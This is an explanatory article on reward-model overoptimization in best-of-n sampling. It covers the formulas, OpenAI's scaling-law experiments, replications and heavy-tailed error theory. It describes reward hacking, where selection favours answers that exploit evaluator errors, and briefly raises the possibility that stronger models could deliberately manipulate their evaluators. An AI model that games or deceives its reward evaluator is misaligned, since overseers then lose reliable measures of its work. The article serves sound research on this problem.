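# Overoptimizing reward models at inference time: what happens as best-of-n and search budgets grow

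## What is best-of-n sampling, and what does it mean to overoptimize a reward model?

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get a better answer from a language model without retraining it. A program draws n answers to the same prompt, scores each with an automatic evaluator, and returns the highest-scoring one. This is sometimes called rejection sampling or reranking. The method takes roughly n times as much computing power as generating a single answer, but it is simple and often works. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that, in a system that answers questions by browsing the web, picking the best of 64 answers did better than reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a model against such scores.

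The evaluator's scores contain errors, and the more answers the program draws, the more likely it is to choose one whose score is much too high. Past some number of samples, the chosen answers can get worse on average while their scores keep rising. Researchers call this overoptimization or reward hacking, and treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, an adage from economics that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

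### The models and the procedure

The language model that writes the answers is the reference model, and its weights stay fixed throughout. The evaluator is usually a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a number. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built theirs from human comparisons. Labelers read a Reddit post with two summaries and picked the better summary. The researchers then took a language model, added an output layer that produces a single number r, and trained it to minimize

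−log σ(r(preferred summary) − r(other summary)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A lead of 2 points thus amounts to a prediction that a labeler would pick the higher-scoring summary 88 percent of the time. Only differences enter the formula, so the scores have no natural zero, and a score of 2.9 means nothing by itself.

The proxy reward is the score used to choose a response, and the true reward is the quality people actually want. The true reward might be agreement with human preference, whether a proof passes a proof checker, or whether a program passes its unit tests (automated checks that compare its output with the expected output), to use the examples in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025). The program that chooses the response has no access to the true reward, which researchers measure afterwards with human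 judges or an answer key. Because human judgments are expensive, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy models on its labels.

With these terms, best-of-n has three steps:

1. Draw n answers independently from the reference model.
2. Compute the proxy reward of each answer.
3. Return the answer with the highest proxy reward.

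An invented example shows how the third step can go wrong. Suppose we ask a model what a 40-dollar ticket costs after its price rises by 10 percent and then falls by 10 percent. The right answer is 39.60 dollars. The six answers below are sorted from lowest to highest proxy reward.

| Rank | Answer | Proxy reward | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Breaks off before reaching a figure | 0.4 | no |
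| 2 | 44, with no working | 0.9 | no |
| 3 | 36, leaving out the increase | 1.3 | no |
| 4 | 39.60, with no working | 1.8 | yes |
| 5 | 39.60, with two lines of working | 2.2 | yes |
| 6 | 40, with a long, tidy explanation of why the changes cancel | 2.9 | no |

Best-of-6 returns 40, a wrong answer, because it has the highest score. This is the only serious error in the scores, which rank both correct answers above the other three wrong ones.

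Real reward models make similar mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues took summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where posters are not asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. Their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the altered summary higher about two times in three. Their 6.7-billion-parameter model scored the original higher in 74.5 percent of cases. But on a different test, the larger model scored a post's title above the same title pasted twice only 58.4 percent of the time, against 84.6 percent for the smaller one.

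### Ranking, verification and the perfect chooser

Best-of-n ranks a batch of answers and always returns one of them, even if they are all poor. In verification, an evaluator accepts or rejects each answer separately, and the program keeps sampling until one passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) draw this distinction in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* and note that many papers blur it by calling a reward model used for ranking a "verifier".

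The two methods respond differently to a bigger budget. In best-of-n, a larger n makes selection stricter, since the winner of 1,000 answers has outscored 999 others. A verifier applies the same test to every answer, so on any one prompt, an accepted answer is equally likely to be right whether it came early or late. Extra draws only raise the chance that the verifier accepts something. The main concern is how often it accepts a wrong answer, which is a false positive. Unit tests sometimes accept wrong answers, but a sound proof checker never does, and Stroebl and colleagues class it as an oracle. Rejecting a right answer is usually less serious, because the program can draw another.

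A perfect chooser picking from k samples would succeed on every problem where at least one sample was correct. The share of such problems is called pass@k. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's Codex models, describes pass@k as the result of having an oracle that knows the unit tests pick the best of k samples. On the paper's 164 programming problems, the 12-billion-parameter Codex had a pass@1 of 28.8 percent and a pass@100 of 72.3 percent.

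Pass@k is the upper limit on the accuracy of any method that selects one of k answers, and real methods can fall far short of it. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from a small Llama model on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, pass@k rose from 82.9 to 98.44 percent, so nearly every problem ended up with at least one correct answer among its samples. They also selected answers by majority vote and with a reward model, but the largest gain from any of these methods over the same range was from 40.50 to 41.41 percent.

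### How hard best-of-n selects

Many papers plot true reward against KL divergence instead of n. KL divergence measures how far the distribution of chosen answers has moved from the reference model. For each answer, divide the probability that best-of-n returns it by the probability that the reference model writes it in a single draw, and take the logarithm; the KL divergence is the average of this logarithm over the answers that best-of-n returns. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. At n = 1 the divergence is zero, and in general the usual formula is

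KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The derivation uses only the answers' ranks. Suppose that no two answers ever tie, and let u be the share of the reference model's output that scores below a given answer. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. All n draws fall below u with probability uⁿ, so the highest has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

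| n | KL divergence (nats) | Chance that the chosen answer outscores one fresh draw |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% |

The chance in the last column is n/(n + 1). Divergence grows slowly with n. Ten times as many samples add at most 2.3 nats, so OpenAI recommends best-of-n only for small amounts of optimization.

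Several papers, including those of Stiennon and colleagues and Gao and colleagues, used the formula as an equality. It is exact when scores are continuous and ties never happen. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is otherwise only an upper bound, because a language model can produce the same text twice and a repeat adds no new option. In their smallest example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n returns the better output almost every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit.

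The formula's error hardly matters for long answers. If no single answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is about 0.02 nats when n = 100 and δ is one in a million. The formula could be badly wrong for one-letter answers to a multiple-choice test.

If the program retries until an answer passes a verifier, the divergence has a simpler formula, minus the logarithm of the acceptance rate. A verifier that accepts one answer in 100 produces a divergence of 4.6 nats, however many draws the program needs. Two methods with the same divergence can still put different amounts of pressure on the evaluator. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve true reward and to overoptimize, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare methods.

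### A whole curve from one pool of answers

The obvious way to measure best-of-100 is to draw 100 answers, keep the winner, check its true reward, and repeat many times. That is wasteful, since each batch yields one data point and serves only one value of n. *WebGPT* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's web-browsing system, contains a better method. Draw one pool of N answers and sort them by ascending proxy reward. Then imagine every possible subset of n answers. Answer i wins a subset exactly when it is in the subset and the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 answers below it. So the probability that answer i is the best of a random n is

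C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Multiply each answer's true reward by this probability and add up, and the result is an unbiased estimate for best-of-n. The same pool serves for every n up to N.

With n = 2, the six ticket answers form 15 possible pairs. Best-of-2 selects answer 4 from three of them and answer 5 from four, so it is correct in 7 of the 15 cases.

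| n | Average proxy reward | Best-of-n correct | Pass@n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 2.15 | 47% | 60% |
| 3 | 2.45 | 45% | 80% |
| 4 | 2.64 | 33% | 93% |
| 5 | 2.78 | 17% | 100% |
| 6 | 2.90 | 0% | 100% |

The pass@n column uses the same kind of counting. If a pool of N answers contains c correct ones, the chance that a random n of them include at least one correct answer is 1 − C(N − c, n)/C(N, n). Plugging the raw success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ gives a biased estimate, which here would be 56 percent at n = 2 instead of 60.

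At n = N, the estimator puts all its weight on one answer per prompt, so the right-hand end of a curve, where a decline would show up, is also the noisiest part. Researchers average over many prompts to reduce the noise. The pool provides no data beyond N, and Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that a curve still rising at N may turn down later.

The measure of true reward can also fail. *WebGPT* used a second reward model, trained on separate data, to predict human preference. This model predicted well up to n = 64, but the paper expected it to overestimate preference at large n, because selection would eventually exploit errors that the two reward models share.

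### Rising more slowly, leveling off, or falling

The average proxy reward of the chosen answer cannot go down as n grows, so a rising score is not evidence that the answers are improving. True reward can behave in three ways, which papers on "reward hacking" do not always distinguish.

The true reward may keep rising as n grows, but more slowly than the proxy. Gao and colleagues worked out a simple case in which the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the true reward and the noise have equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of true reward on average. The winning score therefore overestimates the answer's quality by more as n grows, but drawing more answers still helps.

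True reward may also level off, as it nearly did for Brown and colleagues on MATH. Further samples then waste computing power without making the chosen answers worse.

True reward may also fall as n increases, and only this is overoptimization in the strict sense. Huang and colleagues show an example on grade-school math problems, where best-of-n accuracy first rose above the reference model's and then fell as n increased. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal definition in terms of a "hacking threshold". This is a setting, such as a value of n, beyond which average true reward is always lower than at that setting, even though proxy reward and KL divergence both keep increasing. On a curve that rises and then falls, the threshold is the peak. Because the definition concerns averages, choosing a worse response on one prompt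 does not qualify. Sometimes the peak is at n = 1, so any selection lowers average true reward. Gui and colleagues count those cases separately from a rise followed by a fall.

A widening gap between proxy and true reward can occur with any of the three outcomes, and its size depends on how the researchers scaled the two scores. The direction of the true-reward curve doesn't depend on scaling, so it is the better guide. A small dip in that curve can still be noise, so Gui and colleagues count a decline only if a 95 percent confidence interval for the drop from the peak to the largest n, adjusted for having picked the peak after seeing the data, lies entirely above zero. In one of their tests, on 500 math problems with 256 answers each, they hid the question from the reward model. Accuracy peaked at n = 96 and was 0.8 percentage points lower at n = 256, but the interval ran from a gain of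 0.7 points to a loss of 2.3, so they did not count it as a decline.

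## What did the first measurements of the rise and fall find?

Researchers at OpenAI made the first measurements in three papers between 2020 and 2022. They first used summaries judged by people, then mathematics problems with an answer key, and finally a large reward model in place of the human judges. Replacing the judges let them collect enough data to fit a formula to the curve.

### Summaries judged by people

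In 2020 the standard automatic score for a summary was ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that the summary shares with one written by a person. Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to test whether ROUGE or a reward model made the better target. A 1.3-billion-parameter model wrote up to 2,048 summaries of each Reddit post. ROUGE or one of three reward models scored them, and labelers compared the highest-scoring summary with the one the post's author had written. Best-of-n depends only on how the candidates rank, so the test could compare ROUGE with the reward models even though they use different units.

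Human preference for summaries chosen by ROUGE peaked sooner and much lower than for those chosen by any of the reward models, and it seemed to fall much faster with further selection. This may be because ROUGE judges good summaries less accurately. In a separate test, ROUGE agreed with the labelers about 57 percent of the time on pairs of summaries from models that had only imitated human writing. Agreement fell to about 50 percent, no better than chance, on pairs from models trained with human feedback, which wrote better summaries.

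The two main reward models had an advantage in this test because their training data included human comparisons of summaries that an earlier reward model had picked from as many as 512 candidates. This means they were trained on some of the answers that heavy selection produces.

Later work often cites a different chart from the same paper, in which human preference rises, falls, and finally runs opposite to the reward model's predictions. That chart comes from reinforcement learning, not best-of-n. The researchers trained a series of models against an earlier reward model, with progressively weaker penalties for moving away from the starting point. The most extreme model reached a KL divergence of about 250 nats. Best-of-2,048 reaches 6.6 nats, and reaching 250 would require a 110-digit number of samples. KL divergence is a poor way to compare different methods, and labelers found the two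 methods' summaries similar in quality at equal average proxy reward. Still, the chart is evidence about a reward model that was optimized against far more strongly than is possible by sampling.

### Mathematics with an answer key

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, found the same rise and fall on a task that doesn't depend on human taste. They collected 8,500 grade-school word problems, each needing two to eight steps of arithmetic, and released them as GSM8K. One 6-billion-parameter model wrote solutions, and a second estimated the probability that each solution was correct. The paper calls the second model a verifier, but it worked as a reward model because it ranked solutions. It was trained on 100 solutions to each training problem, which were marked right if the final answer was right, even when the reasoning was faulty.

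Choosing among 100 solutions per problem, the 6-billion-parameter pair slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Accuracy kept rising up to 400 solutions, a divergence of about 5 nats, and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier" eventually outweighs the benefits of search. Ordinary sampling can produce such solutions. If one sample in a thousand is a wrong solution that scores above every correct one, best-of-100 includes one about 10 percent of the time, and best-of-3,200 about 96 percent.

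Another of their experiments fits this explanation. A scoring model much smaller than the model that wrote the solutions still improved accuracy a great deal. The researchers thought this suggested that the scoring may often rely on "relatively coarse heuristics" instead of a thorough check of the reasoning. Such heuristics can separate typical good solutions from typical bad ones but still fail on a rare bad one that looks right.

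Cobbe and colleagues also tried changing the last step. Instead of returning the top-ranked solution, the program took a majority vote on the final answer among the highest-ranked ones. Voting among the top 3 to 5 worked best with 100 solutions, and voting among about the top 30 worked best with 3,200. One wrong solution with an inflated score cannot win such a vote unless others near the top have the same wrong answer. For most of their tests, though, the researchers used 100 solutions, which captured most of the benefit with a modest amount of computation.

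Because the answer key was reliable, this is good evidence that best-of-n can lower true reward. The paper covers only one model size and one kind of problem, and it gives no formula for predicting where true reward peaks.

### A formula for the curve

Gao and colleagues needed many curves to find a formula. Their gold reward model was a 6-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had earlier trained on human preferences. A 1.2-billion-parameter reference model generated answers to a broad range of instructions. The gold model scored pairs of these answers, and the researchers always labeled the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They set aside 10 percent of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They left out two even smaller proxies that did little better than chance.

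They then ran best-of-n with each proxy and measured the gold scores of the winning answers. They normalized the gold scores so that the reference model's average was zero and the variance was one. A gold score of 0.5 is therefore half a standard deviation better than an average single answer.

Write d for the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score of the chosen answers followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

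where α and β are positive numbers fitted to each curve. Near the start d is small, the second term hardly matters, and the score climbs in proportion to d with slope α. The term −βd² grows faster and eventually wins. Gao and colleagues attribute most of this second term to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data.

The square root has a natural explanation if scores follow a normal distribution. The best of n draws then lies roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, and the KL divergence is roughly log n, so the winning score grows about in proportion to d. Ordinary selection with a noisy score would therefore produce a gain like αd, but the −βd² term needs another cause.

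The researchers chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), before running an experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula predicted the results in the new range well. This is stronger evidence than a fit made after the fact, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many patterns of rise and fall. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward itself.

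Reinforcement learning followed a different formula, d(α − β log d), whose curve bends more gently. OpenAI had reported that its reinforcement learning runs typically reached a divergence of about 10 nats before true reward began to fall, and that best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach the same divergence. The peak of best-of-n is not necessarily at 60,000 samples, because the two methods' divergences are not comparable.

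### Where the peak lies

The position of the peak follows from the formula in a few lines. Written out, R(d) = αd − βd², and its slope is α − 2βd. The slope is zero at

d = α/(2β),

which is a KL divergence of α²/(4β²). Putting this d back into the formula gives the height of the peak:

R = α · α/(2β) − β · α²/(4β²) = α²/(4β).

(The paper's chart of predicted maximum scores is labeled α/(2β), which is the peak's position rather than its height.) The score returns to zero, the reference model's average, at d = α/β, where α − βd = 0. This is twice the value of d at the peak, and therefore four times the KL divergence. Beyond that point, best-of-n gives worse answers on average than drawing a single answer from the reference model.

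If the peak is at 2 nats, the formula for KL divergence gives an n of about 19 there, and the whole gain is gone at 8 nats, near n = 8,100. The table shows what happens in between. Its last column depends on α and β only through the position of the peak.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Gain over a single draw, as a share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 52% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 81% |
| 19 | 2.0 | 100% |
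| 100 | 3.6 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 48% |
| 8,100 | 8.0 | 0% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | −53% |

One extra draw brings half the possible gain. The curve is broad at the top, so any n from 6 to 85 keeps at least 90 percent of the possible gain. Missing the best n by a factor of three or four therefore loses little, and the serious losses come from budgets hundreds of times too large.

The higher the divergence at the peak, the more samples it takes to get from the peak to the collapse, because n grows exponentially with divergence. If the peak were at 5 nats, as in Cobbe and colleagues' experiment, the gain would not vanish until 20 nats, which takes more than a billion samples. At 3,200 samples, about 96 percent of the peak gain would remain. Cobbe and colleagues measured accuracy rather than a gold score, so the formula may not apply to their curve. Still, the calculation shows how a study can reach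 the peak with an ordinary budget and see only a shallow dip afterward.

### Larger reward models, more comparisons, larger reference models

Gao and colleagues found that α and β change smoothly with the proxy's size, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. Larger proxies had a smaller β and led to better gold scores. The trend was regular enough to predict the height of the peak for different proxy sizes.

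The formula also shows that if β halves while α stays the same, the peak is twice as high and occurs at four times the KL divergence. In the example above, the best n would rise from 19 to 8,100. A better reward model thus makes much larger budgets safe, but getting the full extra gain in this example takes over 400 times as many samples.

More training data also helped, though the pattern was less regular. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size performed barely better than chance, and using them to select answers brought little gain. Above that number they all improved, and larger ones generally improved faster. Repeating the same data barely helped. A model that guesses has a loss of 0.693 on the usual training measure. Averaged over proxy sizes, one pass through 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686, four passes through the same 2,000 lowered it to 0.684, and one pass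 through 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Larger proxies did not need substantially fewer comparisons than smaller ones to start improving, but the researchers caution that this contradicts some of OpenAI's internal results and may be peculiar to their setup.

They also replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter reference model with a 6-billion-parameter one. The larger model wrote better answers before selection and gained less from it. Gold scores for both models peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same, so the stronger writer did not appear to exploit the reward model's weak points sooner. In this experiment, how far selection could usefully go depended on the reward model and hardly at all on the model that wrote the answers. This result is tentative because they compared only two model sizes.

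### What the gold model cannot settle

The formula describes averages over many prompts, and results on a single prompt can be very different. In one example from the paper, a 12-million-parameter proxy chooses among answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Chosen answer, in brief | Proxy reward | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rambling text about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
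| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Best-of-n selects the right answer, a sponge, at n = 10, but selects worse answers at larger n. The gold score falls and then recovers, and it is highest for the pothole. Most people would surely choose the sponge, so the example also shows the method's main weakness, which is that it uses a model in place of human judges and treats that model's errors as truth.

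Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment measures the mismatch between a proxy and the gold model that labeled its data, but not the mismatch between those labels and what people want. They also note that reward models tend to be correlated with one another. Errors that the proxy and the gold model share do not lower the gold score, so the measured decline may be smaller than the true one.

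There are other reasons not to apply the numbers to present systems. The models belong to the GPT-3 generation, and the largest had 6 billion parameters. Nearly all the results come from one set of prompts, although the researchers mention similar-looking curves in OpenAI's web-browsing system. The formula must also fail eventually, because it predicts a score that falls without limit, while the average score can't be lower than that of the worst answer the reference model can write.

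The models in the experiment were too weak to work out what the evaluator rewards and write answers meant to deceive it. Gao and colleagues thought it plausible that later models could manipulate the evaluator in this way. They wrote that their laws might then break down, and advised caution in extrapolating from the laws.

### Later attempts to repeat the result

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with openly available models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They generated and scored 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which took about 700 hours of GPU time and reached 8.4 nats. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. When they varied the proxy's size and the amount of data, the gold scores followed trends similar to those in the original experiment.

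One important difference was that Coste and colleagues had flipped 25 percent of the training labels, because overoptimization was hard to observe with clean labels at the values of n they could feasibly test. Human annotators often disagree at about that rate, so the noise is realistic, but it means the decline was weaker than one might expect from the original paper.

Coste and colleagues also trained five proxies on identical data, changing only the random seed. The one with the highest test loss showed no overoptimization, while others with lower losses did. This result is in tension with Gao and colleagues' suggestion, based on weak evidence, that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to selection. Small differences in test loss therefore may not reveal which reward model will fail under heavy selection.

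*AlpacaFarm* (2023), which presents a framework for simulating human feedback, also points to label noise. The researchers trained reward models on crowdworkers' preferences, then optimized against them harder by drawing more samples or training longer. The share of answers that people preferred to a fixed competitor's rose and then fell. There was no fall when the labels came from GPT-4 with a single prompt. Those labels agreed with the human majority about as often as another person's did, but varied much less (0.1 for GPT-4 and 0.35 for people on the paper's measure of annotator variance). Randomly flipping some simulated labels seemed enough to bring the decline back, and the decline was strongest when the labels also came from 13 different simulated annotators.

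In the same paper's human evaluations, best-of-1,024 won 50.7 percent of its comparisons, against 44.3 percent for the model that supplied its candidates. So heavy selection still helped overall, though a smaller n might have done better.

Gao and colleagues saw a clear decline without any label noise, so noise cannot be the only cause. They took up to 60,000 samples and used some very small proxies, both of which make a decline easier to see. Noisy labels probably make the proxy worse, as less data or a smaller network does, so that the peak comes at a smaller budget.

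A smaller experiment in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) also found a rise followed by a fall. It used 1-billion-parameter proxies trained on 1,000 to 4,000 comparisons. The proxies were poor evaluators. Their rank correlation with the gold model varied widely, averaging 0.19 for those trained on 1,000 comparisons and 0.36 for those trained on 4,000.

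These studies reproduce the shape of the curve, but none of them refits the formula for best-of-n. The closest work is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which studied methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model and fitted the reinforcement learning formula to the results. The formula fit well, but a quadratic in d, the same kind of curve as the best-of-n formula, had a similar error. Data of this kind may be too coarse to distinguish the two formulas.

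*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), is the most recent study in the same style and focuses on the amount of training data, for which the original paper had found no clean rule. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and ran best-of-n up to n = 8,192. For each proxy they recorded the highest average gold score at any n they tried. With noise-free labels, this peak gain followed a straight line in √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, and the line explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in peak gain.

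That is very slow growth. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a factor of 500, raises √(log M) by only 40 percent. A single smooth curve fitted all ten of the smallest proxies, so a sharp threshold like the one Gao and colleagues saw near 2,000 comparisons is unlikely in this newer setup. The exact form of the curve is less certain, because a straight line in log M fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy, and the square root was clearly better only for the two larger ones.

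Aouad and colleagues support the rule with a simplified mathematical model. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, so even a perfect chooser that knows only those comparisons can do no better than pick the best of 2M. If quality is normally distributed, that best answer is about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average. In this model, comparisons give no information about answers outside the data, whereas a real reward model is useful because it can judge answers it has never seen. The argument therefore makes the slow growth plausible without fully explaining it. Aouad and colleagues also measured only the height of the peak and did not fit the fall beyond it, so the evidence for the formula for the whole best-of-n curve still comes mainly from the 2022 experiments.

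## Why can drawing more answers make the chosen answer worse?

An answer can win best-of-n because it is good, because the reward model scores it too high, or both. Drawing more answers therefore selects more strongly for both quality and error. If the error is just random noise, the chosen answers still improve as n grows. They get worse when the answers with the very highest scores are worse than those with merely high scores.

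### The winner's curse

Khalaf and colleagues compare best-of-n to an auction in which each bidder estimates what an item is worth. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest bid usually comes from someone who estimated too high, so the winner tends to overpay, which economists call the winner's curse.

Suppose again that the proxy reward is the sum of the true reward and independent noise, both normal with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The proxy reward then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages 1.41 × 2.51 = 3.55. On average, half of that score is true reward and half is noise, so the winner's true reward averages 1.77.

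| n | Winner's proxy reward | Winner's true reward | True reward with a perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

At every n, best-of-n achieves 71 percent of the gain a perfect chooser would get. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) derive a more general version of this result in *From Curiosity to Caution*, in which the noise always removes a fixed fraction of the perfect chooser's gain. This kind of noise therefore reduces the gain from selection but cannot turn it into a loss.

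Correlation between quality and error doesn't produce a peak either, as long as the two are jointly normal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out this case. Let a be the variance of the true reward, b the variance of the error, and c their covariance. An answer whose score is m points above average then has a true reward that is, on average,

m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

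points above average. This is a straight line in m. If a + c is positive, more draws always help, and if it is negative, selection does harm from the second draw onward. For true reward to rise and then fall, the relationship between score and quality has to change somewhere along the range of scores.

### Errors with heavy tails

The relationship can change if the error takes extreme values much more often than it would under a normal distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. Formally, e^(tx) times that chance grows without limit for every positive t. The normal distribution has a light tail. Among values at least 4 standard deviations above its mean, fewer than 1 percent are at least 5 above.

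A 2023 forum post by Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, *When is Goodhart Catastrophic?*, explains why heavy tails matter. Suppose quality and error add up to a score of 6. If both are standard normal, a split of 3 and 3 is about 8,100 times as likely as 6 and 0, so a high score usually contains some of each. If both densities are instead proportional to e^(−√|x|), which has heavy tails, 6 and 0 is about 2.8 times as likely as 3 and 3. A very high score then comes almost entirely from one source, and if the error has the heavier tail, that source is nearly always the error.

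Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, turned this into two theorems. Let V be the true reward and X the error, independent of each other, and consider the average of V among answers whose score V + X exceeds a threshold t. As t rises:

- The average of V grows without limit if P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) tends to 0, so that the error's tail is lighter than exponential. V must have a finite mean and no upper bound.
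- The average of V returns to its unselected value if X is subexponential and V has a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail. Subexponential means, roughly, that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them nearly always accounts for almost all of it. The condition on the tails is that t^p · P(V > t)/P(X > t) tends to 0 for some p greater than 1.

Both theorems also apply to best-of-n, because the runner-up's score acts as a threshold that rises as n grows. Given that score, the winner is a random draw from the model's possible answers that score higher.

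Suppose true reward is standard normal and the proxy scores 99 percent of answers perfectly. The other 1 percent get a huge bonus unrelated to their quality, and the bonuses vary so much that the answer with the largest one always wins. Best-of-n then picks the best of the n answers unless the batch includes one with a bonus, in which case it picks an answer of average quality. The chosen answer's average true reward climbs to about 1.53 when n is in the low twenties, then drops to 0.92 at n = 100 and 0.02 at n = 500. This is overoptimization in the strict sense, even though the proxy's error is independent of quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes the same effect for errors that follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true reward's. In that case, proxy and true reward are negatively correlated among the top scores.

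It is less clear whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues drew 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model and scored them with Starling 7B-alpha, an openly available reward model. The scores looked roughly normal, with no sign of a heavy tail. They also searched directly for high-scoring text. The best string they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the chat model would write it with a probability of about e^(−1340), so best-of-n would never find it. But a sample of 16,000 gives little information about rarer answers, and light-tailed scores only suggest that the errors are light-tailed too.

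Light tails also don't guarantee improvement. In a counterexample from the same paper, true reward is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 for middling answers, those with true reward between −1 and 1, and zero for all others, so it averages zero at every level of true reward. Because the proxy is noisy for middling answers but accurate for excellent ones, a score of 10 is far more likely to come from a middling answer with an error of 9 or more than from an answer with a true reward of 10. As a result, the true reward of the selected answers stops growing. The paper gives its limit as 0, but the limit is 1 because selection still favors the better middling answers.

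If errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured should not have happened. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors were not independent of quality. They say OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavier-tailed errors than the open models Kwa and colleagues tested.

### Errors that go with low quality

If a reward model's errors are independent of answer quality, best-of-n cannot push the average true reward below that of a single draw, even if the errors are heavy-tailed. An answer of quality v clears a threshold t if its error exceeds t − v, so a better answer is at least as likely to clear it as a worse one. The answers that clear the threshold are therefore at least as good, on average, as a single draw, and so are the winners of best-of-n. If the winners' average true reward falls below that of a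 single draw, the reward model's errors must favor bad answers.

There are good reasons to expect such errors. A reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's forum post thought independence was implausible, because a proxy can work in ordinary circumstances and fail in unusual ones. For example, smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world with far more lifelike dolls than people.

A small example is enough to produce the whole rise and fall. Suppose a model writes three kinds of answer to a prompt.

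| Kind of answer | Share of draws | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.5% | 0.5 | lowest |
| Good | 10% | 1 | higher |
| Exploit | 0.5% | 0 | highest |

Best-of-n returns an ordinary answer only if all n draws are ordinary, which has probability 0.895ⁿ. It returns an exploit if there is at least one in the batch. The probability that there is none is 0.995ⁿ, so the probability of returning a good answer is 0.995ⁿ − 0.895ⁿ. Multiplying each probability by the true reward gives

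1 · (0.995ⁿ − 0.895ⁿ) + 0.5 · 0.895ⁿ + 0 · (1 − 0.995ⁿ) = 0.995ⁿ − 0.5 · 0.895ⁿ.

| n | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5% | 10.0% | 0.5% | 0.548 |
| 5 | 57.4% | 40.1% | 2.5% | 0.688 |
| 23 | 7.8% | 81.3% | 10.9% | 0.852 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 60.6% | 39.4% | 0.606 |
| 121 | 0.0% | 54.5% | 45.5% | 0.545 |
| 1,000 | 0.0% | 0.7% | 99.3% | 0.007 |

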